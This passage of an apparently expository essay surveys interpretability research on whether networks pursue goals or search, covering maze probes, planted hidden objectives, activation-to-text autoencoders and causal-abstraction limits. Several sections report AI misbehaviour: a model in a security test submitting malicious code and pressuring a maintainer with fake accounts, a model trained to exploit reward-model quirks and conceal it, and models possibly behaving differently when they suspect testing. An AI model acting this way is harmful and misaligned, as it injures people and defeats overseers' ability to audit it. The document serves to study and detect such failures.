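In some mazes, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door. It succeeded every time, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. Of its non-optimal moves, 75% went towards the key. This is weaker evidence that the model favoured the key than it may seem, because there were few non-optimal moves, and in open space about half of all possible moves bring an agent closer to any given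 square.

The clearest result comes from mazes with two equally good routes, one of which contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and its routes differed considerably from those it took through the same mazes without a key. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs when the key was present and 75.5% when it was absent, but with about 100 runs of each kind, this difference could be chance.

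### Is the pull of the key a goal?

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model's training text is responsible. In stories and guides about games, characters who find a key usually take it, and keys usually lead to progress. If they are right, the model has learned an association that the prompt's instructions do not fully suppress. The association would be a summary of corpus statistics that the model uses, and the model would not need to represent having the key as a goal.

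The results fit this account well. The model was most drawn to the key when taking it had no drawback, and the key rarely stopped it from finishing. But a weak preference for collecting keys would produce much the same results. The prompt may also contribute, since it explains what keys and doors are, which may suggest that keys are worth having.

Other versions of the maze could help separate these explanations. If the model moves toward keys because of the word "key", this tendency should weaken when the prompt gives the same object an unfamiliar name. If the model has a goal of collecting keys, it should plan routes around walls to reach one, even when this takes several extra moves, and behave similarly in tasks that look nothing like a maze. If it favors keys only when choosing between equally good routes, there is little reason to call that preference a goal.

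### What the probes recovered

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it began its written reasoning. The probes classified each square of the maze as wall, open space, agent or goal. Probes with one hidden layer averaged about 70% accuracy, with a high of 75.7% on 11×11 mazes, where a linear probe reached only 39.1%. The decoded maps tended to show the agent and the goal on several neighbouring squares, but the most likely square was on average less than two steps from the right one.

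These maps help with the problem of the mouse's nose, because a move that is wrong in the real maze may be right in the maze as the model represents it. Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and found that 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal there. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many failures reflect an inaccurate picture of the maze and not a lack of goal-directedness.

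This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak. In open space, two of the four moves are often optimal, so a map with the goal slightly out of place would make many mistakes look optimal by chance. The real maze also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did. Agreement rose when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes any move more likely to count as optimal.

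After the written reasoning, the accuracy of the maps fell from about 75% to 60%, but the next move became easier to read from the activations. A probe trained to predict the next ten moves got the first one right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it. Activations from before the reasoning were better for predicting sequences of five or more moves, though accuracy was low. The probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would be right in 0.1%, but that baseline is easy to beat because routes often continue in a straight line.

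The reasoning therefore seems to replace a rough picture of the whole problem with a decision about the next step. This matters when probing for a goal, because a probe may detect the model's destination at one point in the text and only its next move at another.

Patching did not confirm that the model uses these maps. The researchers replaced the model's activations with ones from mazes where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they patched all the layers, either at the tokens that describe the maze or at the token just before the move. Patching the maze tokens in every layer is close to giving the model a different maze. Patching had no effect when they changed only one layer at the tokens where the probes had found the map.

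### Moving the target inside a network

Researchers have had more success with smaller networks. In 2023, Mini and colleagues could often redirect their cheese-seeking mouse by raising a single activation. They also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without the cheese in a maze. Subtracting this vector made the mouse largely ignore the cheese, but adding it did not make the mouse seek cheese more reliably.

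These edits change where the target seems to be, or whether there seems to be one, but they don't explain why the network goes there. The network still went to the top-right corner in some mazes, and nobody found a single setting that determined whether it preferred the cheese or the corner. The preference may be spread over many weights, with no separate representation to edit.

Even this is hard to repeat in a language model, whose activations are not laid out like the maze. GPT-OSS-20B gets the goal square from its prompt, which it can read again at every step. An edit at one position leaves the original description intact everywhere else, which may be why only widespread edits had an effect. A goal learned in training might be easier to change if no prompt restated it, but researchers would first have to find it.

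### Characters and lasting aims

A model that predicts text has to predict people who want different things, such as a lawyer trying to win a case or a child trying to stay up late. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), janus argued that a language model is best understood as a simulator, which can produce goal-directed characters without having any of their goals. The prompt determines which character appears.

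The opposing view is that training after this first stage could give the model goals of its own. Developers train the model to respond as one character, the assistant, and then use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks. Over thousands of tasks, training could strengthen whatever helps with nearly all of them, such as finding out how an answer will be graded. The model might then work towards high scores whichever character it is playing, and that aim would belong to the model, unlike the aims of a villain it plays.

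If goals belong to the characters a model plays, they should change when the character changes, and the model should represent the assistant's goals much as it represents those of people in its training text. If later training gives the model goals of its own, those goals should persist across characters and sometimes lead to actions that are out of character for the assistant.

Research on persona features supports the first view. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, and the model began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature that became more active after this training. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Boosting the feature in the original model produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the retrained model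 reduced them. Further training on a few hundred good answers mostly reversed the change.

The simplest explanation is that the training made the model more likely to play a type of character it had already learned from its data. It would be odd for a lasting aim to appear after narrow training on car repairs and vanish after a few hundred good examples. However, the result comes from brief additional training, so we can infer little from it about what months of reinforcement learning on difficult tasks would produce.

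Developers already try to design the character. On its *Alignment* page, Anthropic describes part of its alignment team's work as an attempt to implement an ideal "assistant" persona. If this works completely, the difference between the two views matters less in practice, because a character that the model plays in every conversation has lasting aims. It still matters if an unusual prompt can bring out another character, or if the model sometimes acts on aims that the assistant would reject.

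A model's goals can be hard to identify from its behaviour. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not make the model attack less often, although when asked separately it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. The behaviour alone is consistent with three explanations: the model may have an aim of completing tasks that overrides the assistant's stated values, it may have slipped into the role of an attacker that the test had set up, or it may have failed to apply what it knew.

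### A model with a planted objective

To test whether an audit can uncover a model's hidden aim, researchers need a model whose aim they already know. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained it on documents about supposed quirks of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these quirks and to avoid revealing that it did so.

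The model also exploited quirks it had only read about and never practised exploiting, which separate habits would not explain. It seems to have combined its knowledge of reward models with a general tendency to seek high scores from them, which comes closer to a lasting goal than anything in the rhyming experiments. Seeking a high score accounts for both chocolate in a recipe and quite different oddities in poems and code.

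Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and they identified the objective by combining sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed to identify the objective.

The audit partly supports both views about whose goals a model has. Some auditors had the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as the assistant's. When writing as the user, the model revealed information that it concealed as the assistant. The concealment was therefore specific to the assistant character, as the simulation view predicts. But the model had access to the knowledge behind the objective in both roles, and the objective came from later training. It may be most accurate to say that the assistant has a secret aim, which is just as worrying for users because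 they only interact with the assistant.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to re-audit this model. Agents that could read natural-language translations of the model's activations found the root cause of its behaviour more often than agents with other tools. They sometimes succeeded without the training data, which earlier audits had needed.

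This is progress, but a planted objective is easier to find than one that arises by accident. The training documents described the quirks in plain English, so the model probably represented them in terms that are easy to put into words. The researchers also knew there was something to find. An aim that emerged gradually from rewards on many tasks might have no plain-English description, and auditors would not know when to stop looking.

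### How activations become text

A natural language autoencoder uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a short text z about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training makes the reconstruction AR(z) as close to h as possible, by minimizing the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖².

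Anthropic explains that this substitutes for checking directly whether the text is right, which is impossible because nobody knows what an activation encodes. An earlier method, described in *LatentQA*, trained a decoder on activations paired with questions and answers, and had to generate the answers by machine. The autoencoder needs no such answers after its initial training.

The finished autoencoders recover 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations, and they can also be used for interventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the text the autoencoder produced at the line break in the carrot couplet, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written the second line. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions back into activations, and used the difference to steer the model. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about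 half the time. Some of the new lines were strange, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", so the edit did not create a fully coherent new plan.

In a small test, they used the same technique to change which answers Opus 4.6 expected to earn a reward. Such expectations are closer to goals than a rhyme is, because a model trained by reinforcement learning may use them in many tasks. But they are still information about what earns a reward, and a model could have that information without being motivated by it.

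### Whose expectations the translation reports

The verbalizer is itself a language model, and it can fill gaps with whatever usually appears in similar text. Its training encourages this at first, because before the reconstruction stage it learns to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. At that point, its explanations recover 30 to 40% of the variation. Reconstruction then improves the explanations, but they keep the style of the summaries.

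The explanations also contain mistakes. In the carrot example, one passage gives the final token as "rabbit", but the line ended in "grab it". For a text about a dynasty, an explanation may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such details tend to be false but fit the general theme, and that claims are more likely to be true if they recur at several neighbouring tokens. Reconstruction does not remove these errors, because the wrong king's name may still lead the reconstructor to the right part of the activation space.

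For goals, the most serious risk is that the verbalizer describes a motive when the activation represents only a topic. Suppose an activation represents that a prompt resembles a safety test. The verbalizer was trained on a lot of text about AI systems that behave well only when watched, so it might write that the model suspects a test and is adjusting its behaviour. The claim about suspicion could be accurate while the claim about behaviour is a guess. The reconstructor was trained on the same text, so it could still recover the activation, and the guess would not increase the reconstruction error.

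Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked part of this. Suspicion of a test appeared in their explanations more often on real tests than on conversations with users, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. This shows that the explanations respond to something relevant in the activations, but not whether the model believes it is in a test or merely represents the features that make the text look like one.

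In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The explanations were useful because they pointed to a cause the researchers could check in the data. Without that check, the researchers might have mistaken a strange association for a belief about the user.

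The safest use of these translations is therefore to generate hypotheses. An auditor who reads that a model aims for a high score can look for training data that would teach this, edit the supposed aim, and see whether behaviour changes in several unrelated tasks. It would also help to know how often the tool reports a hidden aim in models that are not supposed to have one. The text could also miss an aim that only slightly affects most activations, because the translations do not capture the remaining 20 to 40% of the variation.

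### What the tools can currently support

Developers already have to judge their models' aims. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claimed only that the expected harm is low. This division resembles the one between lasting aims and characters, since an aim that depends on context can stay hidden if no test recreates that context. Anthropic also listed the possibility that its models recognize tests more often than it believes.

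METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

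Their judgement fits the evidence from audits. Current tools can uncover some aims that researchers planted, suggest causes for odd behaviour, and test whether a particular representation affects what a model does. They cannot show that a model has no hidden aim. To show that, researchers would need to know how often the tools miss aims that nobody planted, and they have no collection of known cases on which to measure this. Barez and colleagues are likewise unsure whether methods that look inside a model are good enough yet for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

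In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term effort to understand neural networks completely. The team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misalignment that they don't put into words. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

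Lindsey's main reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Incident investigations also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

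## Proposed signatures of search and planning, and what experiments can establish

Experiments on games and language models suggest seven signatures of search, though no single measurement can distinguish search from a large collection of heuristics. Each signature is evidence against some explanation based on the training data, but a network can show any of them without searching, or search without showing them.

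### Time, alternatives and evaluation

A network that searches should often do better with more internal computation. Researchers can test this by holding back its output for a few steps, as they did with the Sokoban network, and checking whether it solves more problems. A stored response would be the same however long the network waited, so an improvement is evidence against simple recall. But recognizing a complicated pattern can also take several steps. A network that detects long walls by joining short pieces would need more time for longer walls, even though it compares no options. The test also misses a search that finishes within the normal number of steps, and it doesn't work on a transformer that has to answer in one forward pass.

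Search also needs candidates, and the rejected ones are the most informative. A researcher can look for options that the network represents but doesn't select, suppress the preferred option, and see whether one of the others replaces it. If one does, that is evidence against the network retrieving a single familiar response to each situation. The evidence is weaker in language models, which give every possible next token a probability. After "bread and", both "butter" and "cheese" may be active simply because both are common continuations. A rejected route through an unfamiliar maze is harder to explain by frequency.

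A probe may also compute a plan itself instead of reading one from the network. Arghal and colleagues checked for this by decoding ten planned moves at once with decoders of one, two and four layers. If the decoders had been solving the maze themselves, the largest should have done best, but the two-layer decoder did best overall. A probe can also miss real candidates if the network evaluates them one after another and overwrites each before the researcher looks, or if it searches over threats and constraints instead of moves.

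A search also needs a way to choose among the candidates. To test for one, researchers can find the quantity that seems to score the candidates, raise the score of a losing candidate without changing the candidate itself, and check whether the network now picks it. The score should also respond to consequences, so a route's score should fall when a wall blocks its far end. A preference based only on how common each kind of route was in training would not change. Raising the score can easily give a false positive, because raising almost any activation that feeds into an output makes that output more likely. The test can also miss real searches, because some, such as the Sokoban network's, have no separate score to find.

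### Outcomes and targets

Planning requires the present choice to depend on a represented outcome. Nainani and Watts test language models for this by looking for a feature that promotes a later word, suppressing it early, and letting the model continue. They count the result as planning only if the next token changes, at least one token between it and the later word changes, and the later word disappears. In one programming task, Gemma-2-2B had to sort pairs by their second element, which meant eventually writing the index "1". Suppressing a feature for "1" made the model close the bracket instead of writing a comma, and the index never appeared.

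This test counts against the view that each word follows from the words before it and that the later word has no influence until the model reaches it. Finding the later word with a probe would not be enough, because Ma and Rui found that most of their models carry rhyme information at the line break without using it there. Suppression can also mislead. In another of the programming tasks, suppressing "for" broke the line of code, but the prompt already contained "for", so the edit may have disrupted the model's use of the prompt rather than a plan. Nainani and Watts label such cases "can't say", along with edits that produce nonsense.

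*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) shows that an edit at a supposed planning site can have a strong effect for reasons other than planning. In small open models, interventions at the line break of a couplet almost completely determined the next token, but their effect vanished before the end of the line. The study found no plan for the rhyme there in 8,640 generated lines. The models may choose the rhyme only when they write it, they may be too small to plan, or they may have a plan that the transcoders cannot detect.

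Retargeting tests more than suppression does, because a whole series of choices has to serve the new outcome. A simple rule such as "turn towards the exit" would adapt to a new target even though a memorized route would not, so the test should use targets that the network can reach only by first moving away from them. A failed attempt at retargeting is hard to interpret, because the original target may be spread over many weights or, as in the grid world, the prompt may restate it.

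### Unfamiliar cases and shared machinery

The most direct test for reliance on corpus statistics uses cases where the usual response is wrong, such as a chess position where players normally make a quiet move but only a sacrifice wins. If a network chooses the sacrifice, overall move frequencies can't explain its choice, but a more specific pattern might, for instance if sacrifices near an exposed king often won in its training games. To rule this out, researchers need to know the training data well enough to find positions where the specific patterns also favor the wrong move.

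A network can look ahead and still fail this test. Leela did so in the puzzles from *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* where learned caution overrode its look-ahead.

A general search procedure should also serve more than one task. Researchers can test for this by finding the components that matter in one task, such as chess, and disabling them in another, such as Go. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts separate circuits for these two games. If the same components choose moves in both, separate summaries of each game's data become a poor explanation. Shared components might only keep track of whose turn it is, so researchers have to show that they help choose moves. The test would also miss search if the network had learned a separate search procedure for each game.

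### How the main cases compare

The table applies the signatures to the four cases with the most detailed evidence. "Not met" means researchers looked for a signature and didn't find it. "Untested" includes cases where no suitable experiment exists.

| Signature | Chess (Leela) | Sokoban (DRC) | Couplet (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Grid world (GPT-OSS-20B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from extra internal computation | Untested | Met | Untested | Untested |
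| Represented alternatives, including rejected ones | Partly met | Met | Met | Untested |
| An evaluation that decides among them | Partly met | Partly met | Untested | Untested |
| Present choice depends on a represented outcome | Met | Met | Met | Untested |
| Retargeting | Untested | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| Success where data frequency points the other way | Partly met | Partly met | Untested | Partly met |
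| One mechanism shared across tasks | Partly met | Partly met | Untested | Untested |

Some of these marks are debatable. Jenner and colleagues established that Leela's choice depends on a future move, but the evidence for alternatives comes from Cruz, whose results would also fit two independent pattern detectors. The Sokoban network is marked only "partly met" for retargeting because researchers redirected its routes, not its representation of the targets. In the last row, chess and Sokoban are marked "partly met" for reusing a mechanism within one game. The couplet's mark would be "not met" if the column covered Qwen-3, which uses different circuits for rhymes and articles.

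Probes could read the model's planned moves in the grid world, but nobody altered those moves. Researchers tried to move the represented goal, but editing the positions where they had found the map had no effect. The model only partly passed the test against data frequency, because the useless key attracted it but rarely kept it from reaching the exit.

Heuristics are least able to explain a network that represents several options and chooses between them by their consequences in cases where the familiar choice is wrong. The Sokoban network comes closest to this combination. Counting the marks would be misleading, because a simple rule such as turning towards the exit can satisfy several rows at once.

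### Retargeting the search

Retargeting is also a proposal for making AI systems safe. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth suggested that, with good enough interpretability tools, developers could skip more complicated schemes and "just retarget the search". They would find the system's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intentions, then find its search process and connect the two.

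If this worked, it would remove the problem of a mesa-objective differing from the intended one, because developers would set the objective directly. They would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence. He also thinks they would probably have to write the target in the system's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made. They would probably also have to repeat the procedure during training, he thinks, while the search is still forming.

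The proposal assumes that the system has a usable concept for the target and a general-purpose search that takes its target as an input. The second assumption requires a modular structure, in which the parts that specify what to look for are separate enough from the parts that do the looking that developers can change one and keep the other. NicholasKees and janus point out that this separation is easy to see in hand-written algorithms. The target of Monte Carlo tree search is an evaluation function, and the target of the route-finding algorithm A* is a location. Nobody knows what form the target would take in a learned search.

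Commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* questioned the separation. A* ranks each partial route by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of reaching point n and h(n) estimates the remaining cost to the target. Suppose developers move the target from the right side of a maze to the left but leave h unchanged. The algorithm will keep exploring squares on the right first, and with limited time it may never reach the new target. One commenter argued that powerful systems would depend heavily on such estimates, because no system can compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. If it compares ten plans, or a million, most of the work lies in deciding which plans to generate, and changing the final criterion may not help much.

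Wentworth replied that a system can generate its own estimates by simplifying the problem. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance, a useful estimate for any start and target. He also pointed to people, who can apply the same problem-solving ability to finding housing at short notice or shipping books by Christmas. The commenter accepted that a system could be built this way but still expected real ones to be more specialized.

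Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics for winning. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, its heuristics and tables of solved endgames would be of little use. Wentworth agreed that specialized systems might work like this, but thought most of the catastrophic risk would come from general ones.

The Sokoban network falls between these positions, because retargeting could work for one part of its objective and fail for another. Its kernels extend routes towards targets anywhere on the board, so writing in a new target might well work. But developers who wanted it to prefer the safest route over the first one to connect would have no separate setting to change.

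### Why behaviour cannot decide

Even perfect knowledge of a network's behaviour would not show whether it searches. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a fixed length. It would converse as well as an intelligent person but would only be looking up replies. Similarly, for any task with finitely many situations, one could run a search on every situation in advance and store the results in a table. A system that used the table would behave identically to one that searched.

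Such tables are usually unrealistically large. A 7×7 maze in which every square is either open or a wall has 2⁴⁹ possible layouts. With 49 × 48 choices of start and exit, a complete table needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ entries, far more than any current network could store. A network that solves nearly all such mazes must therefore use a more compact method, which could be search or a set of heuristics that each cover many mazes. So size limits can rule out Block's table, but not every alternative to search.

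*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small networks that, for every input, give each output with exactly the same probability after two time steps. One is recurrent, with four noisy units that all influence one another. The other is a chain that passes a signal in one direction. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information, and the chain has zero. This measure comes from a theory of consciousness and describes how much a system's parts depend on one another as a whole.

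Trials that set the input and read the output after this delay cannot distinguish the two, however many are run. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so in about four. He and colleagues also prove that every recurrent network has a one-way counterpart with the same behaviour at any chosen delay. These results concern integration, not search, but they confirm that networks with the same behaviour can have different mechanisms, and that recording even one internal unit can reveal the difference.

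### The price of a claim about mechanism

He and colleagues generalize this into a theory of what experiments can establish. A researcher makes a claim about a mechanism, such as "these three attention heads carry the answer in more than 90% of cases". Some possible mechanisms would make the claim false. The question is how easily the planned experiments can distinguish the real mechanism θ from the most similar of these, θ′. The answer is the information distance

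D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)).

Here a is a type of experiment, wₐ is the share of trials that use it, and Pₐ gives the probabilities of its results. KL is the average evidence that one trial provides for θ over θ′. D* is the evidence per trial against the false alternative that is hardest to exclude, when the researcher divides the trials among the experiments as well as possible.

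If D* is zero, no amount of data can certify the claim. If it is positive, certification is possible. Any procedure that is sure to certify the claim eventually, and that asserts a false claim with probability at most α, needs an average of at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, this is about 300.

The minimum number of trials rises steeply as the true rate approaches the threshold. In an invented example, the claim is that swapping a certain set of heads changes the answer more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is 95%, D* is about 0.017 and the minimum is about 180 trials. If the true rate is 91%, the gap is one-fifth as large, D* is about 0.0006, and the minimum is about 5,200 trials, almost 30 times as many.

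Researchers need access to the right parts of a network as well as enough trials. In a five-unit network with two hidden units, unlimited recordings of the other three left part of the mechanism undetermined, but a single intervention on a hidden unit resolved the ambiguity. If researchers can't access the part of a model that distinguishes search from heuristics, testing more prompts won't show which one the model uses.

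He and colleagues then audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights. The tasks were naming the capital of a country, answering multiple-choice questions and completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". Before testing each claim that some set of at most k attention heads was sufficient, they registered the candidate sets and predicted a range for the number of interventions needed. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of them.

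Ordinary estimates are less reliable. When the researchers tested every candidate set on 100 prompts and accepted a claim if any set passed, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, they still did so 16% of the time. This is a reason for caution about planning results from a handful of couplets, especially when researchers tried many layers or heads and reported the best.

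The number of experiments needed also depends on the exact claim. One successful example can show that a small set of heads is sufficient, but showing that no smaller set would do requires ruling out every one, which took about 1,000 interventions for single heads and 100,000 to 300,000 for pairs. By establishing both claims, He and colleagues could sometimes determine the exact size of a circuit. Three models from one family recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the model with 1.5 billion weights needed exactly two heads, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion needed exactly three.

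These results are strong evidence about which components carry an answer, but they don't show what algorithm those components run. Two heads could carry either the result of a search or a remembered fact.

### Several explanations for one network

Finding a circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour doesn't establish which algorithm the network uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly, and each had on average about 536 valid interpretations as a series of logic gates.

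The researchers also started with algorithms and looked for them in the network. Several algorithms compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They tested two candidates and found 159 ways to match them to the neurons. Both algorithms passed the intervention tests perfectly, so the tests could not show which one the network used.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that started from circuits grew from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because less of the network was left unused. The problem may therefore be smaller in language models, which have to use their weights for many tasks.

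In the language models tested so far, more than one circuit can still account for the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. A large model has so many possible circuits that some will produce nearly the same result in different ways.

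Two copies of one algorithm in different parts of a network would not change the answer to whether the network performs search, but two different algorithms that fit the same circuit would.

More detailed interventions can sometimes decide between explanations. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), units A and B both copy an input, and the output is on if either unit is on. A circuit with only A reproduces the behaviour, and so does one with only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because both have one unit. But if a researcher switches off A while the input is on, the real network's output stays on and the A-only circuit's goes off, so the A-only explanation is incomplete. The same test on B rules out the B-only explanation.

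### Algorithms that fit any network

Researchers often use causal abstraction to test a proposed algorithm. They match each variable in the algorithm to part of the network's activations, then change the variable and the activations in corresponding ways. If the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts, they count this as evidence that the network implements it. For a maze network, one variable might be the length of the left-hand route. Replacing the matching activations with those from a maze where that route is longer should make the network go right.

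Matching a network's activations to an algorithm's variables requires an alignment map, a function that translates between the two. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves that task. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, that for every layer and every output, some setting of the layer's activations produces that output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables.

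The map can infer the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output after the intervention, and set the activations so that the network produces that output. A sufficiently flexible map could therefore make a network that uses only heuristics appear to run a tree search.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They used an algorithm that tracks the order of the names in sentences like the one about Mary and John. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched Pythia models almost perfectly, including models with random weights. It also matched trained models too small to do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained version of a model that could do the task.

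Restricting researchers to linear maps therefore makes the test more informative, but it assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly, and some evidence suggests they don't always. The restriction also doesn't prevent every false match. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a model with an extra neuron that has no effect on its output. A linear map can still combine this neuron with the direction the model uses for grammatical number and treat the mixture as one feature.

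*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defends the approach and argues that it should be judged in connection with generalization and prediction. The proof by Sutter and colleagues shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. This is a reasonable defence, but in the experiments the flexible maps also worked on held-out examples of the same kind. A convincing test would have to keep the map fixed and apply it to a different kind of example, such as larger mazes or unfamiliar arrangements of walls.

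### Making "this is search" precise

Researchers can use the theory from He and colleagues to work out what it would take to establish a claim. Before applying it to the claim "this network searches," they have to specify what counts as a candidate, what counts as an evaluation, which inputs the claim covers, and how often an intervention must succeed. They also have to specify which alignment maps are allowed, since otherwise almost any network could qualify as searching.

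Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, suggest a partial way around this problem by testing whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They create variants of each model by changing parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether a variant's activations resemble those of its own model more than those of the other. If the two models use the same algorithm, neither model should be consistently closer to the variant.

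One experiment compared transformers that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four hand-written methods sorted the list and two counted the numbers. On a scale where 1 means two models are indistinguishable by this comparison, the average score was 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Researchers could similarly compare a trained maze network with networks built to search. A high score would be useful evidence that the trained network searches, but a low one might only mean that it searches in a way nobody had thought to build.

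Researchers could register and test the claim that, in Sokoban levels of a specified kind, some set of at most five channels in the network determines which of two routes a box takes, and that swapping the values for the two routes reverses the choice in more than 90% of cases. They could also estimate how much work the test would take. If the claim held, it would establish that the network represents two routes and that those channels decide between them. Showing that the values reflect where each route leads would require testing a separate claim about how they change when a wall blocks the far end.

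Showing that a network does not search is harder than showing that it does. One well-specified example can establish that a network searches in a particular way, but ruling out search entirely requires excluding every form it could take, and nobody has a complete list of those forms.
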